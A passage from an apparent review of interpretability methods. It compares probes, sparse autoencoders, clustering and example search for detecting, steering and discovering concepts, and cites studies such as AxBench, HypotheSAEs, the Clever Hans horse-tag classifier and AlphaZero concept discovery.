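Two detection methods based on gradients came last, with scores of 0.426 and 0.246.

The two SAE rows show that most of the detection gap comes from how the feature is chosen. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of the SAE's own features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. That feature scored only 0.695, close to the 0.704 for the SAE in Balasubramanian and Feizi's detection test of HARP. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training labels to pick the best feature, the score rose to 0.917, closing nine tenths of the gap to the top method. The SAE usually had a good detector for the concept, but the automatic descriptions didn't identify it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend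 to be about particular words and to miss more abstract concepts.

The detection scores are weaker evidence about internal states than they seem. Counting words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914, almost the same as the better SAE method. The texts containing a concept evidently had a recognisable vocabulary, perhaps because a language model had been asked to write texts containing that concept.

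Labels helped much less with steering. The linear probe was second in detection but steered worse than either SAE method, and using labels to choose the SAE feature slightly lowered its steering score. Later layers may hardly use a direction even when a probe can read the concept from it. In their position paper on SAEs, Peng and colleagues attribute prompting's lead to language models being trained to follow instructions.

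### Choosing features for steering

Later research suggests that AxBench understated how well SAEs can steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two scores. Both use the words that the feature's direction would make more likely if the model's final output step were applied to it directly. The input score measures how well those words match the text on which the feature fires, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered. For example, a feature that fires on the names of weekdays but does little to make the model write them would have a high input score and a low output score.

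Features with high output scores steered much better than those with high input scores, which were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Automatic descriptions usually come from texts on which a feature fires, so a search by description probably favours features with high input scores. The experiments covered only the Gemma 2 models, steered with one feature at a time.

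In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited AxBench with a new procedure for selecting and describing features, and brought SAE steering close to LoRA's score. This is a large improvement, although LoRA scored well below prompting in the original results. The full procedure uses labels, so the result is stronger evidence for SAEs as a source of directions than for steering without supervision.

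*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour aren't the best set for steering it. Features with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well. This suggests that an SAE can split one concept among several features and that a ranking may include only some of them. Here too, the probe that identifies the useful features needs labels.

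### Matching clusters to concepts

Clusters can come fairly close to a probe at detecting known concepts. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scored each token or image patch by the inner product of its state with a concept's vector, and used the highest score to decide whether the whole input contained the concept. The vector was a probe's direction, the average state of the labelled positive examples, or the centre of one of 1,000 k-means clusters. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3.2 11B Vision, along with the results of asking the model whether the concept was present.

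| Dataset | Probe | Average of labelled states | Best-matching cluster | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, everyday photographs | 0.827 | 0.754 | 0.730 | 0.686 |
| OpenSurfaces, materials in photographs | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.491 |
| Pascal, objects and their parts | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.680 |
| PERSUADE, parts of an argument in essays | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.605 | 0.286 |
| El Capitan, topics in software reviews | 0.696 | 0.525 | 0.682 | 0.512 |
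| GoEmotions, emotions in comments | 0.449 | 0.330 | 0.387 | 0.252 |

The probe beat the clusters on all six datasets, by 0.014 to 0.097. But the clusters beat the average of labelled states on five of them, so labels don't guarantee a better direction. Goldberg and colleagues also describe detection with features from existing SAEs as competitive.

These results overstate how well the clusters work without labels, because Goldberg and colleagues used labels to match them to concepts. For each concept, they tried every candidate cluster on the validation data and kept the one with the highest F1 score. Picking the best of 1,000 can make a useless cluster look good. With only 20 validation pictures, half of them showing the concept, about 21 of 1,000 detectors that guessed at random would get at least 15 right. Goldberg and colleagues had more data than that and reported scores on separate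 test inputs, which removes most of the effect of luck.

Labels helped identify the cluster, and testing on separate data doesn't remove that advantage. Without labels, someone looking for umbrellas would have to look through as many as 1,000 clusters and might settle on one that mostly shows rain. The comparison therefore measures whether a suitable cluster exists, but not how often a person would find it.

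The rule for combining token scores mattered more than the source of the vector. On all six datasets, clusters using the highest token score beat a probe using the average score over all tokens. The averaged probe scored only 0.671 on COCO. Many tokens inside a labelled region score no higher than tokens elsewhere, and detection usually worked best with a threshold that only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's tokens exceeded.

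### Does an SAE lose the concept?

Peng and colleagues explain the detection gap by information loss. An SAE computes its features from the original state, so they can't contain anything about a concept that the state lacked. If $c$ records whether the concept is present, $h$ is the state and $z$ is the list of feature strengths, then

$$I(c; z) \le I(c; h)$$

where $I$ is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The same holds for the rebuilt state, which the SAE computes from $z$.

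The inequality is a theorem, but the two sides can be equal. An SAE can discard a lot of detail about a state without discarding anything about one particular concept. The inequality also ignores how easy the information is to use. Suppose a state is a single number, and a concept is present at −2 and 2 but absent at 0. A linear probe has only one cut-off, so it must get at least one of the three wrong. Now suppose an SAE has one feature for large positive numbers and another for large negative ones:

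| State | Concept | Positive feature | Negative feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | present | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe can add the two features and get all three right. The SAE has put existing information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

Such a rearrangement should help most when there are few examples. A probe on Gemma-2-9B's states has 3,584 weights to learn, and with ten examples, many settings will fit perfectly. If one SAE feature matches the concept, the classifier only has to find that feature and set a cut-off. With very few examples, it can pick the wrong feature. If 131,000 unrelated features each fired on a random 1% of texts, about 13 of them would separate two positive examples from two negative ones by chance. With five of each, almost certainly none would. Real features are harder to tell apart,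 because five examples of a concept often have other things in common.

An SAE could in principle beat a probe on a small training set, even if it loses information. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this advantage at 20 training-set sizes and found none on average. Their probes on SAE features did better when the SAE kept more features active and when the probe took more features as input, which fits the idea that very sparse descriptions leave out useful information.

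Other results suggest that information loss is only part of the explanation. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained probes to sort pictures into 100 classes, using either the original states of three image models or all the features of SAEs built on them. Accuracy was mostly above 0.9 for two of the models and above 0.85 for the third, so the SAEs kept most of the information needed to classify the pictures. The "living room" feature failed in French because it was narrower than the concept, and the French phrase may well have activated other features. In AxBench, choosing a different feature from the same SAE closed most of the gap.

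Improving the dictionaries hasn't yet made much difference to detection. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a standard SAE with one trained to keep more of what classifiers can read from a state. On 113 labelled tasks, probes using one, two or five features did no better with the new version, though the test covered only one pair of SAEs on a small model. Choi and colleagues found that ConSDL, whose dictionaries vary less between runs, performed close to the best SAEs on Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks.

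### Costs and negative results

Labels for a known concept can be cheap. Wu and colleagues put the cost of ReFT-r1 at about $0.008 per concept with 144 generated examples. At that rate, 16,000 concepts would cost about $128. Hand-checked labels cost far more, but an analyst also needs some to verify that an SAE feature or a cluster matches its name. An SAE's large initial cost is easier to justify if someone has already published one for the model, or if the analyst doesn't yet know which concepts to look for.

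| Method | Labels needed for a known concept | Cost before the first concept | Cost per concept or query | Output | What it means if the concept isn't found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | a set of positive and negative examples | little | labelling and a short training run | a probability for each input | with enough examples, the concept is probably not linearly readable at that layer |
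| Neighbour search | none | running the network on a corpus and storing the states | one search, plus reading the results | a ranked list of inputs | little: other properties may have counted more, or the corpus may lack the concept |
| Clustering | none to form clusters, some to match them reliably | storing and clustering the states | reading clusters or scoring them against labels | groups of inputs | little: the concept may be rare or spread over several clusters |
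| SAE feature chosen by description | none | training on up to billions of states, unless an SAE is available | searching the descriptions | a strength for each token | little: a good feature may have a poor description |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | a set of positive and negative examples | the same | labelling, then scoring the features | a strength for each token | this SAE probably has no single matching feature, but the state may still contain the concept |
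| Prompting | none | none | writing an instruction and running the model | a yes/no answer or steered text | almost nothing about the internal states |

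## Whether unlabelled methods find concepts nobody anticipated

Tests on known concepts can't show whether a method would find a concept that nobody had thought of. A sceptic could argue that a search by example never will:

1. The analyst chooses the example.
2. The analyst interprets its neighbours using concepts the analyst already has.
3. The search can therefore return only what the analyst anticipated.

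### Choosing an example and recognising a concept

An example can have properties that the analyst who chose it didn't notice. Suppose a photograph of a horse has the photographer's name printed in the corner. If the classifier relies on the name, the closest neighbours may be other pictures with a name in the corner.

The choice of example limits the search, though. If a property appears in 1% of inputs and the analyst picks 20 at random, the chance that at least one has the property is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Raising this to 95% takes about 300 examples. Analysts who prefer typical examples will do worse if the property is common only among unusual ones. Clustering and SAEs don't start from an example, but they still depend on somebody's choice of corpus.

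Analysts interpret neighbours using concepts they already have, but they can still recognise a concept they didn't expect to find. For example, few people would mention hurdles if asked how a classifier recognises horses, but most would probably notice them quickly in ten pictures of showjumping. Combinations of properties are even harder to list in advance. A list of 1,000 properties has 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to label, but a person may need only a few examples to recognise one of them.

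The sceptic has a stronger case when a concept has no name, because its examples may seem to have nothing in common. Networks may well contain such concepts alongside familiar ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in a program that had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may represent chess in ways that people have no words for. They may also have discarded information that was no longer needed, or stored it in a form that the test couldn't read.

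### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues argue in their position paper that the mixed results for SAEs depend on whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection and steering, the concept is an input, because someone names it in advance. On such tasks, SAEs did worse than simpler methods in AxBench and in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by lowering the priority of SAE research.

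SAEs have done better when the concept is an output, as when a researcher asks which concepts a language model uses to add 36 and 59. In research that Peng and colleagues cite, the active features included one for a final digit of 5 and another for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50. Together these give 95. Few people would have thought to train a probe for the second feature.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher can't specify it in advance as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Their example is surprise, which everyone understands, but which a researcher might not have expected to affect how many people click on a headline. By this definition, analysts can discover unknown concepts using only concepts they already have, so the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow. But the definition also includes the easiest grade of unanticipated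 concept, so successes that meet it may not be evidence that these methods can find concepts without a name.

They also explain why an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a feature fires on only 60% of the headlines that mention surprise. A detector built on it would miss the other 40%, but a researcher looking for ideas needs only enough examples to think of "surprise", and can then label every headline for it without using the feature.

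Since probes can't propose concepts at all, it is more informative to compare SAEs with other methods that produce concepts as outputs.

### What makes people click

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, made such a comparison. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts that predict an outcome:

1. It converts each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, using an existing model, and trains an SAE on the vectors.
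2. It selects a fixed number of features, such as 20, that together predict the outcome.
3. A language model describes each feature.
4. Another language model marks which new texts fit each description, and a statistical test checks whether the description still helps to predict the outcome.

One dataset came from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. The outcome was which of two headlines received a higher share of clicks. The other datasets were restaurant reviews, with the star rating as the outcome, and US congressional speeches from 2005 to 2007, with the speaker's party as the outcome.

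A description is useful only if it predicts the outcome and not just the feature. Movva and colleagues measure this by separation, the difference between the average outcome for texts with a property and for texts without it. If 58% of the headlines that mention surprise win and 42% of the others do, the separation is 0.16. They prove that a description's separation can't differ from its feature's by more than

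$$\frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\text{share of texts without the concept},\ \text{share on which the feature is off})}$$

Precision and recall measure how well the description and the feature match. Suppose each applies to 10% of headlines and they agree on nine tenths of those. Their separations can then differ by at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so if the feature's separation is 0.30, the description's is at least 0.19. If they agree on only six tenths, the limit is 0.44, which is larger than 0.30, so the description might not predict the outcome at all.

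The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses remained significant on new texts, after a correction for testing 20 at once.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE features | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| BERTopic | clusters of text vectors | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| NLParam | neurons trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| HypoGeniC | a language model shown labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 |

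Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. Clusters did worst here, probably because BERTopic groups texts by topic, and headlines on any topic can express surprise. Clusters did much better in another test, where Movva and colleagues hid five topics in a collection of Congressional bills. The F1 score for matching the topics was 0.65 for clusters and 0.67 for SAE features, and a language model judged the clusters' descriptions closer to the right answers. Peng and colleagues' claim therefore seems to extend to clusters when the concept is a topic, but much less when it cuts across topics.

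This applies only partly to nearest-neighbour search. A search by example also produces a concept that the analyst can test on new data. But it covers only what resembles that example, whereas an SAE provides a list of features that a program can check against an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. With nearest-neighbour search, an analyst looking for what makes people click would have to search from many headlines and interpret each set of results before knowing whether it mattered.

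A hypothesis can be significant without being surprising. One finding was that Republicans talked about illegal immigration, and another was that Democrats criticised tax breaks for the wealthy. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) similarly lists criticism of congressional Republicans and routine requests for unanimous consent in the Senate among its hypotheses about Congress.

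Movva and colleagues therefore checked what their hypotheses added to earlier research:

- For speeches, an earlier study had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. The phrases alone predicted the party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses, out of 100 generated, raised this to 0.74, and 28 of them still helped after the researchers accounted for the phrases.
- For headlines, the comparison was with five hypotheses from an earlier study that also used a language model. Adding the 15 new ones raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70, and all 15 still helped.

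These checks show that the hypotheses contain information missing from the earlier lists. They don't show that experts would have failed to suggest the same hypotheses, because nobody asked experts to guess first. Most of the hypotheses belong to the easiest grade, as familiar concepts in a place where the researcher might not have looked. A few are closer to the second grade. One example is criticism of the government for neglecting needs at home while spending on actions abroad, which few people would have a label for but which is easy to recognise.

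The concepts came from the dictionary, with help from labels for the outcome. However, the discoveries are about headlines and speeches, and don't show that a network uses surprise to produce an output. Peng and colleagues cite other studies that used SAEs to investigate language models and their training data. One found that a larger version of OLMo 2 was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Another found that people who rated chatbot responses often preferred toxic ones.

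### Tags on horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a classifier that recognised horses by a tag in the corner of the picture. Clever Hans was a horse that supposedly did arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers explained each prediction with a heatmap, which divides the classifier's score among the pixels:

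$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for picture $x$ and $R_p$ is the part of that score assigned to pixel $p$. If the score for "horse" is 10, the pixels in the tag might account for 7, those in the horse for 2 and the rest of the picture for 1.

About a fifth of the horse pictures in a collection of 9,963 images had a tag naming the picture's source, but nobody had noticed. Removing the tag made a classifier much less likely to recognise a horse, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". This classifier used an older technique called Fisher vectors rather than a neural network. A neural network trained to recognise the same categories relied on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag hardly affected it.

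The researchers first found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. They then tested whether clustering would find it too, using a method called SpRAy:

1. Make a heatmap for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which uses a network of links between similar items.
4. Look for classes whose heatmaps form clearly separate groups, and have a person inspect those groups.

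For horses, this produced four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other signs of riding. The advantage of clustering heatmaps is that they leave out most of what didn't affect the score. Clustering internal states might group the pictures by the horse's colour or the scenery.

Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy revealed that the neural network had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square pictures, so a program had padded the edges of any that weren't square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The aeroplane heatmaps fell into distinct groups, one of which highlighted the padding. Changing how the program padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output, which is good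 evidence that the network relied on the padding.

The tag and the padding are both in the easiest grade, because anyone who works with pictures knows what they are. The padding is better evidence for unlabelled methods, because people had looked for such problems and missed it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds to SpRAy a score for how clearly the groups separate, so people can inspect the most suspicious classes first.

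### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The AlphaZero study aimed for the hardest grade. In the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts without using a query, a cluster or a dictionary. They fitted a direction to AlphaZero's own preferences. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible sequences of moves. If $z_t^+$ is the internal state after step $t$ of the sequence it prefers, and $z_t^-$ is the state after step $t$ of a worse one, the direction $v$ has to satisfy

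$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Suppose the states are (1, 2) and then (2, 3) in the preferred sequence, and (1, 1) and then (3, 1) in the worse one. The direction (0, 1) qualifies, because 2 is more than 1 and 3 is more than 1. The direction (1, 0) fails at the second step, because 2 is less than 3. If several directions qualify, the method favours one that uses few coordinates. The researchers then searched for other positions in which the same direction separated good plans from worse ones.

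Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To see whether each concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and tested it on new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The next stage kept only directions that were easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

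Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried again with new positions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

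Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. But each concept had only about four positions before the teaching and four after it, so one lucky answer could change its result. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves. For the weaker versions of AlphaZero, they had a good control, training on random positions, which taught those versions less than examples of a concept did. The grandmasters had no such control, because all four studied examples of concepts.

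It is also unclear whether these concepts lack a name. Schut and colleagues roughly describe one as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. They write that it isn't immediately clear what the examples of another concept have in common. The concepts probably fall between the second grade and the hardest grade.

The study is still the best reply to the sceptic's claim that people can see only what they already have concepts for. However, the grandmasters knew that AlphaZero's moves were strong, so they had reason to keep studying positions that looked strange. An analyst with a puzzling list of neighbours has no similar assurance that the list is worth studying.

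### What the successes leave out

None of these three studies relied on a search from a single example. The best evidence that such a search can find unanticipated concepts comes from smaller findings, such as Rajani and colleagues' discovery that extra training data had taught BERT to associate "not" with contradiction. Michael and colleagues' finding that BERT separates small numbers from large ones is also of the easiest or second grade, but it came from a method similar to clustering.

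All these methods can miss a concept without any sign of it. A search can't retrieve a picture with a tag if the corpus contains none. If a group makes no sense to the analyst, the natural response is to treat it as noise. Wallace and colleagues found no interpretable examples among the neighbours of film reviews. Those neighbours might have shared nothing, or something that nobody recognised. Schut and colleagues' first filter would also remove a real concept if the weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn it from a few examples.

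Researchers are also more likely to publish a success than a search that found nothing. Suppose analysts run 100 searches. Ten contain an unanticipated concept, and the analysts recognise it in five. They may see patterns where there are none, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did in 14% of random sets. At that rate, the other 90 searches would produce about 13 false discoveries. If the analysts published all 18 discoveries without testing them, most would be false, and readers would not hear about the other 82 searches.

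Testing each concept on new data, as Peng and colleagues recommend, would remove most of the false discoveries, but it wouldn't reveal the five concepts that the analysts missed. Counting missed concepts requires knowing which concepts were there to find.

### Hiding a property on purpose

A fair test would plant a property in a model and hide it from the analyst. It could work as follows:

1. Train 20 models to rely on a hidden property, with a different one for each, and 20 similar models without one. Check that adding or removing the property changes the output only in the first 20.
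2. Ask people who know the task, but not the hidden properties, to list the concepts they would check. Label data for each concept and test whether the models rely on it.
3. Give the models to other analysts, who don't know which kind they have. Provide an unlabelled method, a corpus that contains the property and a fixed amount of time.
4. Ask for the name of one hidden property, or "none".
5. Count the properties that each approach names correctly and the false alarms it raises about the models with nothing to find.

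The list of guesses matters because finding a property is less impressive if people would have checked for it anyway. False alarms matter because most models may have nothing to find. Suppose the results were:

| Approach | Hidden properties found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour search | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Labelled list of guesses | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

If 10 out of 100 models rely on a hidden property, the search would find six of those properties and raise 45 false alarms, while the list would find three and raise nine. The search would be better if suspicions take little effort to check, but the list might be better if they take a lot.

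Somebody has to think of the property in order to plant it, so the test can show whether a method finds something the analyst didn't expect, but not whether it can find a concept nobody has thought of.

Movva and colleagues used part of this design. They marked Wikipedia articles on any of five hidden topics as positive, then had each method generate five hypotheses. HypotheSAEs identified two topics exactly, and its other three answers were related to a hidden topic but too broad or too narrow. Three of NLParam's five answers and two of HypoGeniC's were unrelated to any hidden topic. But the topics were in the data rather than in a model's behaviour, the methods were given the number of topics, and no human analyst took part.

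Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, after adding a false clue to the pictures in one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A model counted as relying on the clue if adding it to other pictures changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For the normal models used as a comparison, the figure was below 10%.

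The researchers tested heatmaps, TCAV and a ranking of training examples by their influence on a prediction. On pictures without the clue, none of these methods conclusively distinguished the models that relied on it from the normal ones. Heatmaps also wrongly suggested that normal models relied on a clue.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Each person saw one kind of explanation or only the model's predictions, and some were told about possible false clues. No method helped the people who weren't told, and only TCAV helped those who were, when the clue was visible. TCAV is therefore most useful to someone who already suspects a false clue.

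These results make the discovery of the tag in the horse pictures look less typical. Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts examining heatmaps of pictures that contained the tag, whereas many of Adebayo and colleagues' participants had little experience and didn't know what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown clues. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test clustering, SAEs or a search for similar internal states, and they didn't compare their participants with a list of guesses. Their experiment could be repeated with the same planted clues and these additions.
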